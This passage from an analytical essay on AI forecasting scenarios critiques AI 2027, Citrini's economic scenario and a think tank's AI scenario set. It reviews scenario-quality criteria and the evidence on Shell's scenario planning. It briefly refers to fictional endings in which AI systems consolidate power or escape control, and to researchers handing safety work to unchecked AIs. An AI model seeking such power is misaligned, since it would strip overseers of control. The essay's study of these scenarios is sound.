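Total income hasn't changed, so total spending falls only if the people who gain income spend less of it than the workers would have. Flight said the scenario requires labour income to collapse and capital income not to be spent at all. That is too strong, since a large enough difference in spending habits would also reduce demand. But he was right that the essay has to show such a difference, and that it can't do so by pointing out that machines buy nothing, because the machines' owners still spend money.

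In Citrini's favour, Lichtenberg also reports that output per person rose in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries while wages stagnated, a period economists call Engels' pause. This makes it plausible that workers could miss out on the gains from AI for a long time, but stagnant wages are a much milder outcome than a collapse in spending.

The essay did start a useful argument. Daly's round-up of responses in *The Convergence Problem* includes Mike Konczal, who put the questions about distribution into formal economic models, and Noah Smith, who called the scenario "just a scary story". Share prices also recovered, and by the end of May the S&P 500 was up almost 11% on the year, according to Rosenthal Pulse's *Weekly Market Pulse* (2026). The recovery doesn't prove that the February fall was a mistake, because three months of other news came in between.

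### When a date matches

In Citrini's story, share prices peak in October 2026. If technology shares fall from a record set that month, anyone who remembers the essay could take the fall as a sign that the story is coming true.

But shares can fall for many reasons, including doubts about whether companies' spending on AI will pay off. In Citrini's story, AI works so well that consumers lose their incomes, while the companies that supply chips and data centres keep thriving. A fall led by chip shares would therefore be evidence against the story's mechanism, even if it happened on the story's date.

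A reader who checks only whether a scenario got the date right may become more confident in its mechanism when other details should make them less confident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives Citrini's mechanism a 5% chance of being at work. A large fall in shares from an October peak has a 30% chance if it is and a 15% chance if it isn't, since shares often fall from a record for other reasons. Seeing the fall raises the 5% to about 10%. But suppose also that chip shares would lead such a fall 10% of the time under Citrini's mechanism and 60% of the time otherwise. If chip shares do lead the fall, the probability drops to less than 2%. Chance matches are also common when many people publish dated scenarios, and readers tend to remember the ones that matched.

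Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* describes a prediction market that counts the scenario as having happened if three of five economic conditions are met before July 2028. The conditions include unemployment over 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. Octagon AI put the market price at 29% in about June 2026. An ordinary financial crisis could meet both of those conditions, so the price partly reflects the general risk of a deep recession. The vivid story may also have pushed the price too high, but nobody knows what traders would have paid without it.

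### What AI 2027 does to its readers

Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, objected soon after *AI 2027* came out that it makes its events look inevitable. She develops the point in a conversation with Jessica Dai, *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. In Huang's view, the emphasis on its authors' research and forecasting credentials gives readers new to the subject the impression that the near future is more or less settled. Astral Codex Ten, for example, introduced Lifland as a superforecaster ranked first in a RAND forecasting programme. The story also leaves out many of the decisions needed to bring its events about. Companies replace workers once AI is good enough, with no account of managers deciding to do so. AI safety researchers hand their work to AIs without enough checks, even though they are the people most afraid of what those AIs might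 do.

The story has one prominent choice, the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. Huang found this bleak rather than empowering, because whether humanity dies out or settles the galaxy depends on two people changing their votes, while everyone else only watches. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the whole story depressing. She would have preferred a version that showed where governments, companies or readers could change events.

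Huang and Dai also complained that the scenario sends mixed signals. It presents a specific line on a graph and a specific sequence of events, but its authors say that their uncertainty is wide and that anything could happen. Huang asked why they should draw readers' attention to one line if the error bars would fill the whole plot. Like Pfleiderer's chameleon models, the scenario can then be treated as a serious forecast when it does well and as an illustration when it does badly. Its authors have partly answered this by grading their predictions in public, including the wrong ones.

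The newspapers confused the story's modal year with a median for a similar reason. A single story has to happen at a particular time, so it can't show the long tail of later dates that makes the median later than the mode.

*AI 2027* anticipated some of these complaints. A footnote, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, says that the story isn't an attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and that its writers hope what it depicts doesn't happen. Kokotajlo also replied to Huang directly. By her account, he doubted that the story would have much influence of that kind, and thought that recommendations would make more sense to people once they had seen where the world was heading by default. She thought he underrated his influence and should have waited until he could publish the story and recommendations together. The recommendations, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out 15 months after the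 story.

Speaking with Sun, Kokotajlo took the prophecy problem seriously. He expected AI companies to use *AI 2027* to raise money and to justify cutting corners on safety, on the grounds that China or a less careful rival would go ahead anyway. He defended the scenario by arguing that the companies would find another justification without it, and that people can't steer away from a danger they haven't heard about. Both claims are plausible, but so is Huang's worry that frightened readers will give up, and the evidence on either side is anecdotal.

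Kokotajlo admitted that some readers take the team to be more confident than it is, although he thought most did not. His remedy is to publish more branches, so that readers see a tree of possible futures. Outsiders haven't helped much so far. A contest for new scenarios drew about 15 entries, most of them poor. A second branch also doesn't necessarily make disaster look avoidable. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* treats the race ending as the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles".

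Reading about more futures made Tetlock's experts overestimate the likelihood of many of them at once, which is a further reason for caution. More branches would help most if each had a probability and the total came to 100%. Longterm Wiki reports that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called *AI 2027* "undeniably vivid" but said it lacked the probabilities a forecast needs. The timelines forecast published with the story gives many probabilities for when a superhuman coder will arrive, but not for the two endings.

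## How do scenario planners judge the quality of a scenario?

Many scenario planners reject Marcus's assumption, in his complaint about *AI 2027*, that a good scenario comes with a probability. They have to decide whether a scenario is worth using years before events can test it, so they look for qualities that a reader can check today.

### Six criteria

Planners' lists of quality criteria differ but overlap a good deal. One standard source is a 2013 review of scenario planning by Amer, Daim and Jetter. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) draws on that review and on earlier handbooks for five criteria: a scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to a decision, challenging to current beliefs, and different from the other scenarios in the set. *Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures* (Gall, Vallet and colleagues, 2023) also lists transparency, because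 outsiders can't verify a scenario if its authors hide the choices they made.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate their criteria with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, using their own events. War breaks out between Egypt and Israel, the United States resupplies Israel, and the oil cartel OPEC responds with an embargo. Shell wants to know whether importing countries will still be able to buy oil. Each criterion rules out a different faulty version of this story.

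| Criterion | What a reader checks | A version that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Could each step happen, and does each actor have a reason to take it? | OPEC imposes an embargo that serves none of its aims |
| Internal consistency | Can everything in the story be true together? | OPEC breaks up, but its joint embargo stays in force |
| Relevance | Does the ending change something the decision-maker cares about? | War breaks out, but importers can buy as much oil as before |
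| Challenge | Does the ending differ from what the organisation expects? | OPEC stays united and the region stays at peace |
| Difference | Does the ending differ from those of the other scenarios? | Two stories both end with a war and a divided OPEC, and only the order of events differs |
| Transparency | Can an outsider find the assumptions and the reasons for them? | The author never explains why OPEC stays united |

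Plausibility is the hardest of these to judge. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues call it a central criterion and ask how it differs from probability, consistency and desirability. Abdelwahed and colleagues test it by checking whether each actor's step serves that actor's aims, responds to another actor's action, or prepares for a later step that does either. The result depends on which aims the analyst records. If the analyst forgets to record that OPEC wants an embargo, the test rejects the embargo scenario, even though it is the one closest to what happened in 1973.

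How plausible a scenario seems depends partly on what the analyst knows. *Scenario success criteria* (Bradfield, 2012) quotes Kahn and Wiener's remark that most sequences of events seem plausible only because they have happened, and that "a man who knew no history might not believe any".

Climate modellers have a firmer test for older scenarios. Under the criteria published by IAMC, a consortium of research groups that model climate policy, a scenario fails if its figures for past years don't match the historical data. A scenario that was once possible can fail later, when data arrive for the years it projected. AI scenarios go out of date quickly. Two of the six curves that titotal drew through METR's data in 2025 had failed by late 2026.

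How much a scenario challenges its readers depends on who they are, since a story that would astonish a finance minister may be familiar to people at an AI company. Bradfield, who watched groups of MBA students build scenarios, warns that a rushed process tends to produce little more than combinations of well-known factors.

### Do different raters agree?

Criteria for judging scenarios aren't much use if two people can apply them to the same scenario and reach opposite verdicts. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) added creativity to criteria from the research literature and turned them into a method for scoring crisis-management scenarios. Before using the method in their own research, they tested it with scholars and practitioners to see how far different raters agreed.

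In an invented example of such a test, two raters each score three scenarios out of five. If they give the first scenario 5 and 4, the second 3 and 3, and the third 1 and 2, they rank the scenarios in the same order. The intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, is 0.86. If they instead give the scenarios 5 and 2, 3 and 3, and 1 and 4, they rank them in opposite orders and the correlation falls below zero.

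High agreement means that a method gives similar results when different people use it. It doesn't mean that high-scoring scenarios are useful, because raters with the same background may overlook the same problems.

Some criteria are easier to meet than others. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal trained people in a technique from intelligence analysis and asked them what might follow within six months if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. The resulting scenarios were more likely to be good on coherence than on completeness, relevance, plausibility or transparency. People apparently find it easy to write a coherent story. Coherence alone is weak evidence that a scenario is good, because it also led Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters to overrate detailed stories.

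Scenarios that people wrote first also did better on relevance and transparency than later ones. Readers might therefore look hardest at the scenarios written last, which in *AI 2027* would be the slowdown ending. Dhami and colleagues found no difference in quality between best-case, worst-case and baseline scenarios. But Önkal and Dhami describe differences between these types when people used a simpler technique, in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*.

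### A consistency test by hand

Readers usually judge a scenario's consistency by feel. Cross-impact balance, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, uses arithmetic instead. An analyst lists the important factors and the possible states of each, then scores how strongly each state favours or hinders each state of the other factors, from −3 to +3. A combination of states is consistent if, when the scores from the other factors are added up, no factor has an alternative state with a higher total than its current one.

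The example below has three factors with two states each. The scores are invented for illustration, and an expert might well dispute all of them. A negative score is an equally strong push towards the opposite state.

| If this is the case | Push towards fast AI progress | Push towards rivalry between states | Push towards strict regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | – | +2 | +1 |
| Slow AI progress | – | −1 | −1 |
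| Rivalry | +2 | – | −3 |
| Cooperation | −1 | – | +2 |
| Strict regulation | −2 | −1 | – |
| Loose regulation | +1 | +1 | – |

Take a world with fast progress, rivalry and loose regulation. To check each factor, we add the pushes from the other two.

- Progress: +2 from rivalry and +1 from loose regulation make +3, which favours fast progress.
- Relations: +2 from fast progress and +1 from loose regulation make +3, which favours rivalry.
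- Regulation: +1 from fast progress and −3 from rivalry make −2, which favours loose regulation.

Every total favours the state its factor is already in, so the combination is consistent. Many people would prefer a combination of fast progress, cooperation and strict regulation.

- Progress: −1 from cooperation and −2 from strict regulation make −3, which favours slow progress.
- Relations: +2 from fast progress and −1 from strict regulation make +1, which favours rivalry.
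- Regulation: +1 from fast progress and +2 from cooperation make +3, which favours strict regulation.

Two of the three factors are under pressure to change, so this combination fails. It would pass if progress were slow instead of fast. Only two of the eight possible combinations pass: fast progress with rivalry and loose regulation, and slow progress with cooperation and strict regulation.

The result is only as reliable as the scores, but the method shows which scores matter. The combination of fast progress, rivalry and strict regulation fails only because rivalry's effect on regulation is scored −3. Someone might object that governments in a race would regulate AI companies more tightly, to stop the other side from stealing their models. Changing the −3 to −1 is enough to make the combination pass, so two people who disagree about whether that future is possible can focus on that score.

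The method also assumes that the world has reached a stable state. A combination that can't last may still exist for a year or two, and with AI a lot could happen in that time. For example, a government might sign a treaty while progress is still fast, and the treaty might take years to have any effect.

### Searching for futures that differ

Cross-impact balance produces a combination of states but does not explain how the world reaches it. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that produces the sequence of events. An analyst describes the present, the events that can happen, the conditions each event needs and the aims of the actors, and sets a limit on the number of events. The program then looks for every ending that a story within the limit can reach while passing the tests for plausibility, consistency, relevance and challenge. It returns one story for each ending. The researchers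 call this diversity planning because the goal is to find as many different endings as possible rather than the most likely one.

They tried it on relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021. Each ending specifies which of the 15 pairs of countries are at war, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, endings are conceivable. With a limit of five events, the program reached eight of these endings. Five pairs were at war in at least one of the eight. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs had.

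Five pairs picked at random would include all three of these wars only about 2% of the time, but random picking is a weak baseline because Iran was already hostile to Israel and the United States in the program's starting data. The researchers also wrote the rules after the wars happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a test.

The program's stories were less accurate than their endings. In the story where Russia invades, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support. In the story that ends with only Iran and the United States at war, Iran strikes first, whereas in reality the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and Iran retaliated. Another story comes closer, because Iran and Israel are already fighting when the United States strikes.

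Abdelwahed and colleagues say that familiar futures get no advantage, because the program doesn't rank stories by likelihood. But its limit on length favours endings that take few events to reach. Stories limited to four events reach five different endings, while those limited to seven reach 11. No story with five events has China at war, but this reflects how many steps such a war takes in the model, not how likely it is.

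In a second case study, about shipping through the Suez Canal, the program missed the factory stoppages of January 2024 for the same reason. In the model, a stoppage can happen only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. This kind of search could easily miss AI catastrophes that consist of many small steps, like Christiano's "whimper".

The test for challenge also has a drawback. The program discards the ending the organisation expects, in this case peace between all six countries, so every story it returns contains a war. A trading company that read only these stories would have no peaceful one to compare them with.

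### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Like many planners, Abdelwahed and colleagues treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible and give none of them a probability. *Climate Change Scenarios* describes scenarios as "possible, plausible, internally consistent but not necessarily probable". A 2014 article by Ramírez and Selin contrasts plausibility with probability. A scenario is plausible if there is a believable route to it, but judging how probable it is requires weighing that route against all the others.

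Planners also have a practical reason to leave probabilities out. If one of four scenarios is given a 60% probability, managers are likely to prepare for that one and ignore the rest. They would then be relying on a single forecast, which the scenarios were supposed to replace.

The best-known argument about whether scenarios should have probabilities was over climate scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future emissions without saying how likely each was. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year that policymakers needed to know how likely dangerous warming was, and that if the experts didn't tell them, people who knew less would make up their own probabilities.

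Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices. Scientists can estimate probabilities for a physical system by measuring it repeatedly, but society's future happens only once, and people may change course because of a scenario they read.

As Schneider predicted, leaving out probabilities didn't stop readers from treating one scenario as the expected one. Many researchers later described the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 as "business as usual", although its designers had meant it as a high-end case. Hausfather and Peters criticized this in *Nature* in 2020.

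The same thing could happen with AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published scenarios about advanced AI for policymakers, consisting of five storylines with two endings each. It considered adding likelihoods but left them out so that readers would take each possibility seriously.

| Storyline | Endings |
|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
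| Big AI | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

If a reader assumes that all ten endings are equally likely, the probability they give each storyline depends on how the centre divided up its material. They will give an arms race a 20% chance because two of the ten endings belong to that storyline. The centre at first planned only one, an acute conflict, and added the other after experts commented on a draft. Had it kept just the first and left the other storylines unchanged, the same reader would have given an arms race 11%.

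None of this makes the experts' own probabilities reliable, and Grübler and Nakicenovic's point applies strongly to AI, where a few companies and governments make many of the important choices. A reasonable compromise is to give rough probability ranges for broad outcomes, such as AI progress stalling before 2030, and leave some probability for futures the scenarios don't cover. Individual stories don't need probabilities, because any story that detailed is very unlikely. Planners can also do without probabilities when one policy works well in every scenario, but they need them to judge an expensive precaution that helps in only one.

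### How the Centre for Future Generations built its set

The centre worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It started with 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed most relevant to decisions and most independent of one another. It turned each of these into a yes-or-no question. For example, the answer for automated AI research is yes if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast.

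Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, mostly by looking at two or three factors at a time. It sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups, wrote a year-by-year story for each group, and revised the stories using comments from 20 outside experts.

The centre's account gives four combinations that it discarded:

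1. There is no automated AI research and no reliable method for aligning very capable AI.
2. One developer is a clear front-runner and the American lead over China is narrow, but there is no multilateral safety agreement.
3. Powerful AI models are available for anyone to download, and guardrails against misuse are inadequate.
4. The United States and China are in an arms race without automated AI research.

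Applied literally, these rules remove 302 combinations and leave 210. Most of the way from 210 to ten was therefore a matter of judgement.

Two of the rules also contain mistakes. The list of factors defines a "narrow" American lead as less than a year, but the explanation of the second rule defines it as at least a year. The rule makes sense with the first definition, because an American developer can't be both a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. With the second definition, the two conditions are compatible, so the rule excludes consistent futures.

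The third rule is reversed. The centre says it left out futures in which downloadable models are *not* misused, but the rule as written removes futures in which guardrails fail. Correcting it would replace 70 of the 210 combinations. These are probably slips in the write-up, since one of the published endings, Decentralised Mayhem, involves AI-driven cyberattacks.

The fourth rule is a more serious problem, because it excludes something that could happen. The centre assumes that governments won't start an arms race until AI can automate research. But governments can race because of what they believe about a rival, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

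A cross-impact balance would have made such judgements easier to challenge, but it would have taken a lot of work. Nine factors with two states each need 144 scores, compared with 12 in the example above.

### Scoring the set

| Criterion | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Mixed | Outside experts reviewed the drafts, but the set rules out an arms race that starts early |
| Internal consistency | Mixed | The team checked small groups of factors, but used one definition in two opposite ways |
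| Relevance | Strong | The team chose factors that could change investments, treaties or research priorities |
| Challenge | Fairly strong | The set includes both a stall and a takeoff, so most readers will meet a future they don't expect |
| Difference | Mixed | The endings differ a great deal, but the published indicators can't always tell them apart |
| Transparency | Strong | The centre published its factors, some of its rules and its reviewers' names |

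The score for difference needs some explanation. The centre tracks two numbers in every scenario: the size of the largest training run and AI's score on RE-Bench. The Take-off storyline has two endings, a success and Loss of Control, in which AI systems try to consolidate power. The RE-Bench scores are identical in both from 2029, and according to the centre's notes, training runs start growing unusually fast in Loss of Control only in 2031. A policymaker who watched these two numbers would get no warning before then.

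The choice of reviewers is a reason to be careful when judging the scenarios' plausibility and challenge. The centre excluded people who worked in industry, to keep commercial interests out. But its reviewers include Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and Davidson of Forethought. Their comments are well informed, but any resemblance between the centre's scenarios and *AI 2027* or Forethought's model isn't independent support for either.

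The Plateau storyline may soon fail the climate modellers' test. In it, AI agents show only limited ability at long research tasks in 2025, and progress stalls in 2028. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes a stall look less likely, but doesn't rule one out.

### When the criteria conflict

The centre says it left out the combination of downloadable models and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This made the set more relevant to policymakers but less representative of possible futures. If the centre applied this rule throughout, powerful downloadable models lead to large-scale harm in every scenario where they appear. A reader may conclude that openness causes misuse, when the pattern comes from the centre's choice of scenarios. The set could help a government prepare for misuse, but it is a poor guide to whether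 the government should restrict such models.

Scenarios that challenge an audience often seem implausible to it. Gall and colleagues report that people make more use of scenarios they find plausible, although plausibility alone isn't enough. The scenarios that would teach people most may be the ones they find hardest to believe, such as the scenario of an all-powerful company, which players of *Intelligence Rising* kept rejecting. If a team removes everything its audience finds implausible, it will be left with scenarios the audience already had in mind.

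Analysts who score the influences between factors rely on current beliefs about how the world works, so a consistency test can also reject futures that would overturn those beliefs. A team might therefore keep one scenario that fails the test and explain which belief would have to be wrong for it to happen.

The number of scenarios is also a compromise. According to Gall and colleagues, two scenarios encourage either-or thinking, while 20 are too many to work with. The centre aimed for about ten and merged futures that differed only in detail, which lost some variations that a specialist might have cared about. For instance, a biosecurity official might need three versions of a future that a finance ministry could treat as one.

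## Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Scenarios can meet every quality criterion and still not change anyone's plans. Planners usually cite the story of Shell and the 1973 oil shock as evidence that scenarios improve decisions, and it has persuaded many companies. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, said they used scenario planning (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*).

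### Wack's account of the oil shock

Wack's team reached its warning by asking what each oil-exporting country would want. Demand for Middle Eastern oil was rising fast, and most exporters would be pumping at full technical capacity by 1976. Iran could spend whatever it earned, but its reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. No exporter had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the money. The planners concluded that exporters would hold back production and prices would jump.

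Wack uses the term "predetermined elements" for developments whose causes are already in place but whose consequences are still to come. For example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can expect something extraordinary at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later.

In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. Three had an oil supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement with the exporters was due for renegotiation. The other three assumed there would somehow be enough energy, mainly to show how much that would require. The "three miracles" scenario required large discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters willing to run down their reserves, and no wars or accidents in a system without spare capacity.

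Top management took notice, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. Wack decided that a good document was not enough and that his job was to change how managers saw the world. The 1973 scenarios therefore described what the disruption would mean for each group of managers. Exploration managers would soon lose most of their concessions, and refiners would soon be in a slow-growing industry. Wack says that this worked, but also that the events of October 1973 convinced anyone who still had doubts, so even on his account it is hard to separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the embargo.

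### How much of the credit survives

Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, remembers some of this differently. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) gives $6.15 a barrel as the highest oil price in Shell's January 1973 scenarios. Jefferson had earlier given one of Shell's chairmen a guess of $10 to $12, and he recalls that the actual rise was in line with it. The highest price in the scenarios was therefore little more than half of what one well-informed economist had guessed.

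The two men also disagree about dates. Wack writes that the planners used the image of a canoeist approaching rapids to prepare managers during 1973. Jefferson says that "the Rapids" first appeared in a scenario report of October 1974, a year after the embargo. He mentions a May 1973 paper that warned governments of a threat to the industrialised world, though its authors conceded that its assumption was extreme. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives, dates the start of the planners' work on the Rapids to 1971.

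That history also describes how Wack's followers turned the story into something of a myth. It mentions a study by the rival company BP that foresaw exporters restricting supply, so Shell's scenarios were not the only way to anticipate the problem. It argues that Shell wanted the scenarios for more than its own planning. The company showed them to British and American policymakers to warn them about the exporters' cartel, and used them to present oil companies as guardians of the common good. Scenarios can serve those purposes without improving any decision inside the company.

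Jefferson's history describes a clear case of scenarios leading to a bad decision. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power supplied much more of the world's energy. In 1973 Shell paid heavily for half of Gulf General Atomics, which had designed a new type of reactor. It sold its share back in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Shell's former head of planning recalled that the scenario team's work led directly to the company's investments in coal and nuclear energy.

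Shell made a better decision in 1975, when its chemicals business was considering a major expansion because sales had picked up. Jefferson persuaded its planners that customers were only refilling their stocks. He says the team's medium-term scenarios helped him make the case.

The analysis of the exporters' interests deserves its reputation, since the team presented it 13 months before the embargo. But the disruption came about two years earlier than in the scenarios, prices rose further than in any of them, and most of the company hadn't acted. Nobody knows what Shell's managers would have done without the scenarios. Despite his corrections, Jefferson still considers the method a huge advantage to the company.

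Other organisations may not be able to copy Shell's approach. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) points out that Shell spent a great deal of money and staff time on its scenarios and needed several years and many attempts before they had any effect.

### Experiments with students

Phadnis and colleagues searched for experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgement and found only three, all with students. Two of them tested confidence and got opposite results.

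In experiments published in 1993, Schoemaker tested whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. People who give a range for an uncertain quantity usually make it too narrow. A manager might say that next year's market share will almost certainly be between 18% and 22%, but the actual figure often falls outside such ranges. Schoemaker's MBA students made forecasts about strategic issues they had chosen themselves, such as profit margins, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. He suggested that a detailed story makes an unusual outcome seem more likely than it is, which offsets people's tendency to ignore such outcomes.

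In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population up to 50 years ahead. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than students who had used none.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the conflict. The first is that only the 1996 study had a control group, so the MBA students might have widened their ranges even without the scenarios, simply because they were asked to think about the question again. The second is that the MBA students knew more about what they were forecasting. Reading a scenario may help people who know a business well notice a risk they had overlooked, while it may give people who have never thought about Chicago's murder rate in 2046 their first reason to believe any number.

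The word "confidence" may also refer to either the narrowness of a range or the belief that it contains the answer, and scenarios could lower the first while raising the second. A manager who widens a market share estimate from 18–22% to 12–28% is admitting more uncertainty, but may feel surer than before that the answer lies inside the range.

Widening forecast ranges improves them only if they were too narrow. If someone's 90% ranges already contain the right answer 90% of the time, widening them makes the forecasts less informative.

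In the third experiment, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, people may accept a project with a 70% chance of success but reject one with a 30% chance of failure. Scenario planning reduced this bias, and the students who used it rated their decisions more highly. The framing result is more useful than the ratings, because people who have put effort into a method have a reason to think well of their decisions.

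### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues ran the most realistic tests, in three workshops at American transport agencies. The agencies had to decide which roads, railways and port facilities their regions would need over the next 30 years. Each agency invited people who knew the region's freight business, including company owners, transport executives and government planners, and told them their views would inform its plans.

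Each expert first said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. A few days later, they read one of three or four scenarios, which the researchers had assigned at random within each type of organisation. At the workshop, experts with the same scenario discussed it together, judged how useful each investment would be in that future, and then answered the original questions again. After lunch, all the groups met, watched videos of the other scenarios and compared their judgements. Everyone then answered the questions a third time.

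The table compares the first and last answers in two of the workshops.

| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | 16 | 15 |
| Pairs of before-and-after judgements | 343 | 285 |
| Judgements that changed | 55% | 69% |
| Confidence before | 46% of answers "highly certain" | average 0.811 |
| Confidence after | 46% of answers "highly certain" | average 0.814 |

Most individual judgements changed, but average confidence stayed almost the same. At the state transport department, the share of answers favouring an investment fell from 80% to 73%.

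After working with a single scenario, experts became more favourable to an investment that was useful in that scenario and less favourable to one that was not. How far their views moved depended on how confident they had been beforehand. This may help explain why the student experiments conflict. Average confidence will rise if scenarios mostly support what people already think and fall if they mostly contradict it.

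The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's opinion. Some answers may have changed because the experts talked with each other for a day, or because people answer the same question differently on different days. The judgements also came from only a few dozen people per workshop, so 343 pairs of judgements are much weaker evidence than pairs from 343 different people would be. The evidence for the finding about single scenarios is stronger, because each expert was assigned a scenario at random.

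That finding is mixed news for scenario planning. The questionnaire asked what the agency should do, and the agency faced the same uncertain future whichever scenario an expert was given. An expert who is given a scenario with booming ports and then recommends a port has perhaps learned something about ports, but may also have begun to treat the scenario as a forecast. In the afternoon the experts could correct for this by hearing from the other groups. Phadnis and colleagues also found that after using several scenarios, experts preferred more flexible ways of investing.

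### What the reviews found

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people make about scenarios. Four researchers carried out the review at RAND, where Kahn had started the method, so hostility to scenarios is unlikely to explain the finding. Balarezo and Nielsen reached a similar conclusion from 137 articles in 2017.

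| Outcome | What researchers found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of thinking | Mild signs of change among 129 people in ten firms | No control group and a short gap between surveys |
| Communication | Participants rated their own conversation skills more highly afterwards | Self-ratings |
| Learning | Nine people at an educational institution thought that their organisation was learning more | Tiny sample, and nobody measured what they had learned |
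| Choices | Freight experts preferred more flexible investments | No control group |
| Company results | In two British industries, firms that used scenarios had higher profits | Few firms, and many other differences between them |

Not every result was positive. Two researchers surveyed participants before and after a scenario exercise and found no sign that their views had changed. Sedor studied managers who explained disappointing financial results to analysts. The analysts made more optimistic forecasts when the managers presented their recovery plans as a scenario. A later systematic review, reported in Gökmen's *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry* (2022), found evidence for several of the benefits that planners hope for, but also found undesirable effects on users.

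The two larger reviews interpret the same study of company results differently. The European Environment Agency emphasises the higher profits and returns on capital among British water suppliers and computer consultancies that used scenarios. Balarezo and Nielsen consider the evidence tenuous and add that these firms did worse on some non-financial measures. Phadnis and colleagues also caution that successful firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning.

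The agency's reviewers found no thorough test of the claim that matters most to planners. Nobody had checked years later whether organisations that had used scenarios had chosen strategies that held up better.

Scenarios should at least help people prepare for surprises, but many sets contain none. Of 22 scenario studies in one comparison, only 11 included a sharp break with the past, and none of the studies based on models did. Another researcher looked at 13 studies of Russia's future and found much the same few stories in all of them, such as a best case, a worst case and more of the same. *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) followed Shell's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016 and found that even Shell's scenarios had missed some major developments.

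Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, ask how scenario planning works when it does, rather than whether it works in general. In a realist synthesis, researchers search the literature for mechanisms (the reasoning that leads people to respond) and the conditions under which they operate. The standard illustration is a security camera in a car park. It may cut crime because thieves fear being caught, or because it reminds drivers to lock their cars. If everyone already locks up, only the first mechanism can help. The outcome Frith and Tapinos study is a change in how managers think. That is reasonable to study, but managers can change how they think and go on to make worse decisions, as Shell perhaps did with its reactor.

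### Why the benefits are hard to measure

Good decisions often look bad afterwards. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a reserve of a vital material, and there is a 20% chance of a shortage that would cost $100 million without it. The reserve prevents an average of $20 million in losses, so it is worth buying. But there is an 80% chance that no shortage comes, in which case an auditor who looks only at the outcome will report that the government wasted $10 million.

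These accidents average out only over a large number of decisions. Suppose 60% of decisions turn out well with scenario planning and 50% without it, which would be a big improvement. Researchers would need almost 390 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A company may make only a few decisions a decade on the scale of buying into a reactor business, and finding out whether a port was worth building may take 30 years.

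Comparing organisations is difficult too. Balarezo and Nielsen note that American firms took up scenarios in large numbers after a series of economic shocks. A firm that starts using scenarios just after a shock will probably do better in the following years whatever method it uses, because the shock is over. Much of the evidence also comes from consultants describing their own projects, and they have little reason to publish failures.

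A ministry could avoid some of these problems if it plans to run the same exercise in 20 departments. It could draw lots to decide which 10 go first, then compare the written plans of all 20 before the other 10 take part. The comparison would show whether the exercise had changed the plans, and independent readers who didn't know which departments had taken part could judge whether it had improved them. It wouldn't show whose plans work out best. Every department would eventually take part, so the ministry wouldn't have to deny anyone the exercise, which was the obstacle at the transport agencies.

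### From oil and freight to transformative AI

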